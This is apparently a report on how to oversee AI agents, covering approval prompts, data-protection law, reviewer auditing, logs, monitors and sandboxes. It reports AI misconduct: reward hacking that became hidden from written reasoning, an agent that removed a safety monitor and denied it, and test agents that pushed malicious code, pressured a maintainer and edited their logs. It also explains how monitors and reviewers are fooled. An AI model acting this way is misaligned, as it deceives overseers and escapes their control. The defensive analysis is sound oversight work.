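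The reason for a limit determines what evidence should prompt a review of it. If the housing office requires approval for routine payments only because the agent makes mistakes, a good record should count against the requirement. For changes to bank details, the office should ask whether it can now reverse a fraudulent change. Refusals involve all three grounds for a limit, so a lower error rate alone would not justify handing them to the agent.

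### Why cyber security agencies advise starting with low-risk tasks

In May 2026, the Australian government published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise organisations to deploy agents in phases, increase access and autonomy gradually, and reverse the increases if the agents fail. Before automating a repetitive task, organisations should consider abolishing it instead, according to the guidance.

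The agencies group their reasons under five kinds of risk, with hypothetical examples:

- **Privilege.** A company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the trusted agent carried out the actions.
- **Design and configuration.** A system checks permissions only when it starts up, so an attacker can exploit a permission that should have lapsed.
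- **Behaviour.** An agent with the goal of keeping a system running disables security updates, because updates require restarts.
- **Structure.** One agent produces a false result, other agents accept it as true, and the failure spreads.
- **Accountability.** Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their fragmented logs make it hard to find the cause.

Testing does not yet offer much reassurance. The agencies warn that small differences in wording can change results, that tests only partly reproduce real conditions, and that agents may behave differently while being tested. The agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until methods and standards mature.

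The agencies recommend prior human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and they want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is required. They also want agents to stop and consult a person in uncertain situations, as in the previous section's referral rule, under which an agent refers cases to a person when it is unsure. These recommendations are compatible if the agent can add approval points but never remove one.

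The guidance describes plausible ways for agents to fail but doesn't estimate how often they do, so it cannot show that restricting them to low-risk tasks is worth the lost benefits. Read literally, it would also stop the housing office's agent from reading payslips, since they contain sensitive data. But it also describes safeguards for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if every organisation kept to low-risk tasks, so it makes most sense as advice about where to begin. Most of its reasons concern error and attack, so they should weaken as security improves, while the advice on hard-to-reverse actions should last longer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say little about the claim to a human judgement. Their examples of actions that need approval are system resets, deletion of critical records and data leaving a network.

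### Laws that require a person to decide

Data protection law comes closer to recognising that claim. The main rule in the European Union is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version. Some US states have narrower laws for particular professions. California's SB 1120 covers health insurers' decisions about treatment, and Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act covers therapy.

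| Law | In force | What it restricts | What it requires of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | May 2018 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A real part in the decision, unless an exception applies |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Fully since 5 February 2026 | The same kind of decision, mainly where it uses sensitive data | Intervention on request; "meaningful" involvement if the decision is not to count as automated |
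| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software that denies, delays or changes care on grounds of medical necessity | A competent licensed clinician considers the individual case and decides |
| Illinois, therapy act | August 2025 | AI that makes therapeutic decisions or talks to clients as a therapist | A licensed professional conducts the therapy and approves any treatment plan |

The EU rule is broad but has large exceptions. An organisation can automate a significant decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The reviewer must have the "authority and capability to change the decision", according to European Data Protection Board guidance quoted by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

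The word "solely" leaves the biggest gap, because an organisation can try to avoid the rule by adding a person at the end of the process. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

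The EU may yet loosen Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the European Commission's proposal would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. In March, the digital rights group EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise among member states appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February, and the two sides can then negotiate. The existing article applies until they agree on a new text.

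The UK has already moved from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the ICO, as quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy. An organisation can now automate many significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity. The housing office's agent might lawfully refuse an application on the basis of income alone, but the office would need explicit consent or a specific legal basis if the agent also used the tenant's medical records.

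Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Ministers can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which cases count as meaningful involvement. The intelligence services have a much weaker standard. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, apparently even if that person never uses it.

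California's law is stricter about who decides. The person must be clinically competent and consider the patient's own history, so a manager without clinical training would not qualify. But the law sets no minimum time for the review, and its ban on software decisions covers denials, delays and changes, not approvals. Leaving out approvals makes sense if the aim is to protect patients from wrongful refusals, though it means software can still approve unnecessary treatment.

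The Illinois law goes further by reserving the conversation, as well as the decision, for people. A therapist can use AI for administrative work but cannot let it conduct therapy. This protects a client who needs a human relationship, but it may take a cheaper source of help away from someone who can't afford a therapist. It is also unclear how the law applies to general-purpose chatbots that people use for emotional support but that no company markets as therapy.

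All these laws depend on whether the person really makes the decision. Under the test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design the scoring system does not count, because the designers never consider the individual candidate.

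Most of the employers the ICO examined thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that the tools were often making the decisions. In one case study, the software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicks the button. The same process can therefore give a successful candidate a human decision and an unsuccessful one an automated decision.

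An employer in this position can either give every candidate meaningful consideration or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards. The safeguards will often cost less, since only some rejected candidates will ask for a person to intervene. The right to a human judgement has little practical value for a candidate who never learns how to challenge the result.

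## When human approval works and when it fails

The recruitment manager who glances at red-rated candidates before rejecting them can overrule the software but rarely does. Approval points for AI agents can have the same problem. The agent stops, a person clicks "approve" with little scrutiny, and the log records a human decision. Two studies from August 2026 measured how often human approvers stop bad actions. They stopped about 14% in one study and about 60% in the other, and comparing the two gives some clues about how to design an approval point.

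### What an approval point is for

The most obvious purpose of human approval is to catch errors before they do harm. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, find two further purposes in the legal literature. Approval gives the law somebody to hold responsible, since an AI system cannot compensate a victim and the threat of liability does not deter it. It also lets a person respond to the circumstances of whoever the decision affects. Their example is a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns that the student looks after younger siblings, and extends a deadline.

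Human approval serves several purposes, and each requires something different from the approver. To catch errors, approvers need skill, information and attention. They can fairly be held responsible only if they have the power to refuse and enough time to use it. To show respect for the person affected, they must learn something about that person's case. A housing officer who approves 300 payments an hour has 12 seconds for each and can do little more than sign the file.

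Corrêa and colleagues list the usual obstacles to human oversight: overseers rely too much on the AI, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it. They still consider a human check preferable as an extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view.

### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as certain systems used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate, to:

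- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Most of this describes what Baum and Laux call a switch, since overseers can step in but the system carries on if they do nothing. Article 14 contains one gate. If a system identifies people remotely from their biometric data, the deployer must not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

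Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they believe no earlier EU law named any cognitive bias. They see several weaknesses in how the Act handles it.

First, the Act requires only awareness of automation bias. An overseer can understand the bias and still approve a request without reading it. The duty also falls on the provider, which controls the system's design, although the bias has organisational and motivational causes too. The deployer controls the workload, the targets and the penalties for being slow. It must appoint competent overseers, but Article 14 does not make it responsible for their awareness of the bias.

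Enforcement is also difficult because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system requires a regulator to show what the overseer should have decided, and for many decisions nobody knows. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. A deployer can also test overseers on cases where it already knows the right answer, as Anthropic did.

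### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would take over most of these approvals on several of its plans, and published a comparison of the two methods to support the change.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

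Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the check disagreed, and the remaining numbers in this table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
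| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the automated check to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the check alone. Adding people who review in this way therefore makes the system barely safer.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have seen so many. But testers missed roughly 83% of dangerous commands even near the start, so fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the failures. A deployer that only cut the number of prompts would still have a serious problem.

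### How much weight the test can bear

With 1,053 people, the margin of error on the 13.6% figure is about two percentage points either way, so chance is a minor concern and the study's set-up matters more.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers interrupt it less. The testers were working in somebody else's test environment, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this affects how careful people are. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and 31% of those who answered the questions about permissions said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent ran in a controlled environment. A developer guarding a company's live database might therefore do much better than 13.6%.

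Other features of the test, by contrast, could have made human approval look more reliable than it is in ordinary use. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while real mistakes often look like sensible steps towards the user's goal.

Anthropic's article does not report how often the testers or the check refused *safe* commands in this experiment. That matters because a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%.

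Most importantly, the test had no group of careful reviewers. The researchers did not report telling any testers to look for dangerous commands, giving them more time, or showing them fewer prompts. The test compared an automated check with routine clicking. In an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic acknowledges that switching to automated approval is "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully. The August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

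In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that automated checking is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he noted that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He worries most about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads, and he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that an attacker could use to do harm. That seems right as a first step, because it doesn't depend on a person or a machine spotting the attack. Automated checks also fail, so a deployer that relies on one has to find out how often.

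### What users do outside the laboratory

Anthropic's usage data is consistent with users approving prompts out of routine. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts (93% in the earlier post). By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some kinds of command run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off.

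A 97% approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. The rate is worrying only because the experiment shows that people also approve commands they should refuse.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which shows that they engage with the plans and are willing to say no. Claude presents a plan before the work starts, and the plan describes the whole approach in ordinary language, with plenty to disagree with. Many of these rejections probably reflect taste or a change of mind, so the figure does not show that users would catch a dangerous plan.

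Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent did something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their projects could explain some of the gap.

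Independent evidence points the same way, though it is self-reported. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of a faster tool.

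Encouragingly, about 77% of these practitioners also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. The dangerous command in Anthropic's test should have triggered that extra care, but for most testers it did not. Either people overstate their care or the test environment made them less careful.

### Green's earlier critique

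Critics of human oversight expected results like these well before agents became common. Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and identified two flaws. First, people could not do what the policies expected, because they tended to defer to the algorithm even after training. Second, the policies made officials feel safe enough to adopt faulty tools, while vendors and agencies could leave front-line staff to take the blame. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green's later, more mundane explanation for the first flaw, which is that overseers have tight schedules and many cases.

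Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to agencies. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that case before the agency could use the algorithm.

Green was writing about government algorithms that inform officials' decisions. An agent that runs commands raises somewhat different problems, but the demand for evidence still applies well. Under Green's rule, a company could not call its approval button a safeguard until it had measured what problems the people pressing it catch. Anthropic's figures suggest that many approval buttons would not meet this standard.

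### When reviewers do better

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) got a better result from people with no professional software background. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and spending. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven went beyond them, such as trying to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and read private messages.

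The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the overreaching actions and approved 94% of the necessary ones, so they were telling the two apart. They took only about eight seconds per action.

Several things may have helped. The session was short, so participants had little time to tire. Each request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. An offer of a $25 lounge pass is easier to judge than a line of code, which may mean little even to a programmer in a hurry. The tasks differ too much for the gap between 60% and 14% to show how much any one of these mattered. Some of the overreach was also mild. Nearly nine in ten participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only one in five let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

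Yan's main finding came from a second group of 35, who set standing rules in advance. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group blocked only 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. They felt as much in control as everyone else.

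A "never" rule removed some requests, so the two groups did not see exactly the same ones, and the experiment cannot explain why the second group approved so many. But it shows that "ask" is less cautious than it looks. None of the day's tasks needed private information, so participants could have chosen "never" for it without losing anything, but only 10 of the 35 did.

Incident reports suggest that approval requests do real damage when users can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports about agents and files partly to user review. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user what the command would do. For instance, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

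Even a clear request may not give the person approving it enough information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Suppose the housing office's agent asks to copy a list of tenants into an empty folder, and an officer agrees. An hour later, the agent asks to share that folder with a contractor. Each request looks harmless, but together they leak the tenants' data.

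### Designing an approval point

These results favour a small number of approval points, since a reviewer who spends attention on harmless requests has less left for the dangerous one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that a system that refers more actions to a person can be less safe than one that refers fewer. This finding has not been tested on people, but the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is what such a model would predict.

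Like the cyber security agencies, IMDA recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions. It also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users who want less risk can require approval for other actions, such as purchases above a certain amount. The deployer should block actions that the agent should never take instead of asking for approval, since people may well say yes.

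Long tasks also need checks partway through, even when no single step is dangerous. If an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of a 30-step task and the user looks only at the end, the agent may have to redo the 26 later steps. A check after step 10 would limit that to six. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks to minimise the total time users spend confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing work. In a test with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, the intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred them.

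Zhou and colleagues aimed to save time on mistakes users could repair. For an irreversible step, the check has to come before the step, even if the timing model places it later.

An approval request should explain what will change, whom it will affect, and whether anyone can reverse it. Tencent's CodeBuddy translates complex commands into ordinary language. For one database command, it explains that the command will make a compressed backup and leave the original data unchanged, and it says where the backup will be saved. The housing office could likewise replace "Approve payment 4471?" with "Pay $640 to a tenant whose recorded income halved this month. The payslip does not match the income on file."

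The wording of an approval request is also a security risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Google DeepMind research on attackers who might flood reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. The deployer should therefore generate the description from the action the system is about to take, not from the agent's account. Approval should cover that exact action and lapse if anything changes. For the tenants' folder, the request would also have to mention the earlier step.

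A yes-or-no button suits simple requests. For more complicated ones, IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit the agent's plan, and for high-risk actions, requiring a written reason. The Singapore Consensus describes products that already go beyond yes or no. OpenAI's Operator agent had a "watch mode" that required the user's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person who changes its details. Salerno and colleagues add that users need a way to reject a whole approach. Otherwise the agent may propose a slightly different version of the same bad idea.

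Shavit and colleagues raised minimum review times as a possible defence against rubber-stamping, but left the question open. A minimum review time stops people from approving instantly, but it can't make them read the request. If it applied to dozens of prompts an hour, many users would switch the prompts off, as users already do in a quarter of Claude Code sessions. A minimum makes more sense for rare, serious decisions.

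Human approval fails when reviewers get more requests than they can read. If a proper review takes four minutes, one officer can do about 100 in a seven-hour day. An office that sends that officer 500 requests a day is in effect choosing to let most of them through unread. The reviewer also needs to know the subject, because somebody who cannot write software cannot judge whether an agent's code is sound. IMDA advises that the system should refuse an action by default when no reviewer is available.

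### Measuring what reviewers catch

IMDA recommends that organisations audit their reviewers regularly. It suggests tracking the override rate (how often people reject or change what the agent proposes) and response times. A low override rate or very fast responses may mean that reviewers are approving proposals without properly checking them. Organisations can also look for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

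Override rates and response times are easy to collect, since the system already logs the clicks, but they are also easy to misread. Suppose 2% of the housing office's payments are incorrect, and two officers each reject 2% of the payments they see. If one rejects all the incorrect payments and no others, while the other rejects payments at random, their override rates are the same, but the first catches every error and the second catches about 2% of them. Likewise, a fast response may come from a bored reviewer or from an expert with an easy case. Sudden changes are more informative. If an officer's median response time drops from three minutes to ten seconds over a month, a manager should find out why.

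The office can measure the catch rate itself by planting errors, much as Anthropic swapped in a dangerous command. It would copy old applications, alter the copies so that the payment is wrong, and mix them into the normal queue. A separate control must block every planted payment, even if an officer approves it. Officers should know that the office runs these tests, but not which cases are planted.

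If the office plants 100 errors among 10,000 payments and officers catch 60, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%. Under the housing office's cost test, review pays for itself only if officers catch more than 50% of errors, so this result is barely good enough. With 400 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 55% to 65%. At $4 a review, checking the 100 planted errors costs $400 in officers' time, compared with $40,000 for all the real payments.

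The catch rate also gives an estimate of the errors that nobody noticed, which the override rate alone cannot provide. If officers found 120 real errors in the same period and they catch 60%, there were probably about 200, and 80 got through. At $400 each, the missed errors cost about $32,000.

If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the office will overestimate how well its officers catch mistakes. It should base the planted errors on past mistakes, vary them, and place some late in a shift to check whether tired officers miss more. Planting too many could also distort the estimate, because officers who see mistakes more often may start looking harder. The office also has to count how often officers reject correct payments, or it will reward those who reject everything.

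Testing each person once, as in Anthropic's study, can measure how a group performs but gives almost no information about any individual. An office should therefore be slow to discipline an officer over one missed case.

Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch mistakes. To find out whether approval serves the tenants, the office would have to ask tenants whether anyone considered their circumstances, and check how often an officer changed a decision after hearing from a tenant. An office that wants its officers to be accountable for payments should also check that they can refuse a payment without missing a target.

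If the catch rate is low, the office can send its officers fewer requests, explain them better or allow more time, and then test again. If the rate stays low, the office should stop counting approval as a safeguard against errors and restrict what the agent can do. Keeping the approval button would mainly get officers blamed for mistakes they had little chance of catching.

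## Supervising without approving every step

If the housing office lets its agent make routine payments without approval, it still needs ways to notice mistakes and limit the damage. It can shape how the agent behaves when instructions are unclear, keep a record of its actions, have a second AI system watch it, restrict where and for how long it runs, and make sure somebody can stop it. Shavit and colleagues recommend combining such measures because each can fail.

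### Default behaviour

Users rarely state everything they want, so an agent needs defaults. When it knows little about a user's preferences, Shavit and colleagues suggest it lean towards the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. Suppose a tenant's payslip is unreadable. The housing office's agent could refuse the application, guess the tenant's income or ask for another copy. Asking is the least disruptive choice because the office can still refuse or guess later. But a tenant close to eviction loses days while the agent waits.

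Developers can also train agents to ask when they are unsure what the user wants. Frequent questions take up time the agent is meant to save, and the answers may contain sensitive information. The agent also has to recognise when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models often overestimate their accuracy, so an agent that misreads a rule may be too confident to ask about it.

OpenAI publishes its defaults in the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases its users did not foresee. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants"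 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*) substitutes its own judgement for theirs. As a compromise, OpenAI allows the model to raise something the user has overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has made.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an example from the revised Model Spec. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a chocolate fondant. Ordering it immediately would ignore the earlier request, and refusing would give that request too much weight. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or the user would rather wait a little.

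Telling a model to use judgement also gives it autonomy, because it fills gaps in its instructions with decisions that no person made. If the housing office tells its agent to clear the backlog by Friday, the agent has to decide whether to start with the easiest cases, how long to wait for missing documents, and perhaps whether to close incomplete applications. It might close 40 of them because it judged that the office would want this. The office's permission table would be unchanged, but the agent would have made decisions that the table reserves for people.

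The developer sets part of the agent's autonomy and can change that part later by training models to follow a new version of the Spec. A deployer that changes models should therefore retest how its agent handles unclear instructions and when it refers decisions to a person.

The Spec limits this autonomy through rules, each with a level that determines who can override it. No instruction in a conversation can override a top-level rule. At that level, the model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, pause or shut it down, even if it is confident that they are wrong. Mowshowitz points out a new note against getting round a restriction through delegation or indirect action, which would cover the agent in section one that emails a person and persuades them to do what it cannot. The model also needs explicit, specific permission for side effects that burden the user far more than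 the request implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. That rule used to be at the top level, but users can now override it.

These are aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" them. A week before the revision, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give a model little help with difficult cases. This is a serious weakness because the document is meant for situations that instructions don't cover.

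### Action logs

A log records what the agent did so that people can check it afterwards. It barely slows the agent, so it can cover far more actions than people could approve in advance. Shavit and colleagues sensibly add that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. The housing office can use a log to find and withdraw an unnecessary request for documents, but after a payment to a fraudster, the log is mostly useful for tracing the money.

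Few people will read a complete log, but a random sample can reveal a repeated mistake. If a share p of the entries contain an error and reviewers recognise a share q of the errors they see, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n entries is

1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

If 2% of payments are wrong and reviewers recognise 60% of errors, checking a random sample of 150 payments gives them about an 84% chance of finding at least one error. At $4 a review, this costs $600, compared with $40,000 to review all 10,000 payments. Most of the errors will go uncorrected, but the office can learn that something is wrong in time to fix the cause. Sampling works badly for rare disasters because it will almost certainly miss them.

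### Readable reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A supervisor who reads it can notice, before seeing the results, that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. Shavit and colleagues consider this reasoning a convenient source of information, but one with several weaknesses. Models do not always rely on the reasoning they write, the text can become too long for anyone to follow, and an agent that has to explain its actions afterwards is likely to make up a reason.

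Google discovered another weakness by accident. Developers train models by rewarding good results, but models sometimes learn to earn the reward through a shortcut without doing the intended work, which is called "reward hacking". For example, a coding model might alter a test so that a broken program passes. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

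Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61% over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them increased from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

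To see how this affects the evidence, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 solutions were hacks at the start and that the 26% rise was in the number of hacks.

| Per 1,000 solutions | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks that the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |
| Chance that a solution with clean reasoning is a hack | 1.2% | 5% |

The model still mentioned most of its hacks at the end, so its reasoning was still worth reading. An admission of cheating is good evidence of a problem, but the lack of one became much weaker evidence that there was no problem.

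The run was small and not part of any production model, so the numbers may not carry over to products. But in a comparable Google run where the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. A deployer usually cannot check whether a developer has made the same mistake.

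Some models may also be able to control what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when the model was released because no benchmark for it existed yet.

### Automated monitors

An automated monitor doesn't get tired, and the one in Anthropic's experiment blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers refused. A monitor can also make human review more efficient. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, and a monitor flags nine of them along with 1% of the safe actions. A reviewer then has about 109 alerts to read, and about one in 12 is for a dangerous action, compared with one action in 1,000 without the monitor.

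Monitoring costs money and reduces privacy. Shavit and colleagues estimate that checking everything an agent writes with the same underlying model could double the cost of running it, and a monitor that writes out its reasoning would cost more. A smaller monitor is cheaper but may miss misbehaviour by a more capable agent, although recognising a mistake is often easier than doing the work correctly. Deployers that compete on price have a reason to skimp on monitoring. If they keep sensitive records for the monitor, users may also censor themselves, and a government could use the same system for surveillance.

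The monitor can also fail for the same reason as the agent. Instructions that an attacker hides in a document to hijack the agent may also hijack the monitor when it reads that document. Two monitors that each miss 11% of dangerous actions would together miss 1.2% if their failures were independent, but 11% if they missed exactly the same actions. A deployer should therefore test its safeguards together on planted attacks rather than multiply their separate failure rates.

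### Confinement, time limits and off-switches

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do even if nobody notices that anything is wrong. It also makes the agent less useful, since an agent without access to email cannot ask a tenant for a payslip. Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that existing sandboxes might not contain highly capable agents.

ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026), from a British accountancy body, describes an incident in July 2026 that showed what agents may do without such limits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running a test with open internet access and the usual safeguards against misuse switched off. Agents, mostly running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. A human maintainer caught the attempt, and it failed.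 After people raised the alarm, agents edited their earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The test shows why an agent should have no power to change its own log. It does not show how often ordinary products behave as this agent did, because the institute had removed protections that those products would normally have. The test also complicates the case for replacing approval with supervision, because the safeguard that worked was an approval point. The maintainer had to accept the code before it could enter the project. He or she knew the code and had good reason to care about the result, unlike a tester clicking through prompts in somebody else's project.

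On 20 August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice in response to several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to first ask how much autonomy a system needs, and not to rely only on safeguards built into the model. They should run higher-risk agents in sandboxes, block network connections by default where possible, and give each agent its own identity with short-lived access to only what its task requires. A named person should be responsible for the agent's operation, and people should monitor high-risk activity as it happens and be able to halt it immediately. The NCSC also warns that an agent may find weaknesses in the controls around it, so even a good sandbox needs monitoring.

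As a further backstop, Shavit and colleagues suggest that an agent could "time out" periodically until a person reviews its work and lets it continue. This limits the damage from an unnoticed mistake, but it interrupts good work too, and the reviewer may renew permission without looking. Time is also a poor measure of risk for some actions, since an agent can delete a database in its first second. A limit on the number of payments or the total amount paid would protect the housing office better.

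An off-switch's usefulness depends on how quickly somebody notices the problem. Suppose the agent misreads a rule and makes one faulty payment a minute, at an average loss of $400. If an officer notices after three hours and takes a minute to stop it, the office loses $72,400. Making the switch instant would save $400 of that, while noticing after 30 minutes would save $60,000. If the agent had to stop for review every hour, and the reviewer caught the mistake at the first review, the loss would be $24,000.

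Stopping the agent partway through a task can also cause problems. It may have paid half the tenants on a list without recording which half, or sent instructions to other software that keeps running. The NCSC advises organisations to be able to cut an agent's network access and its connection to the underlying model. This works without the agent's cooperation, which the Model Spec can request but not guarantee.

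### How people supervise coding agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, is one of the few large studies of what people do when they can choose how closely to supervise. The company analysed sessions in Claude Code and 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. (A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file.)

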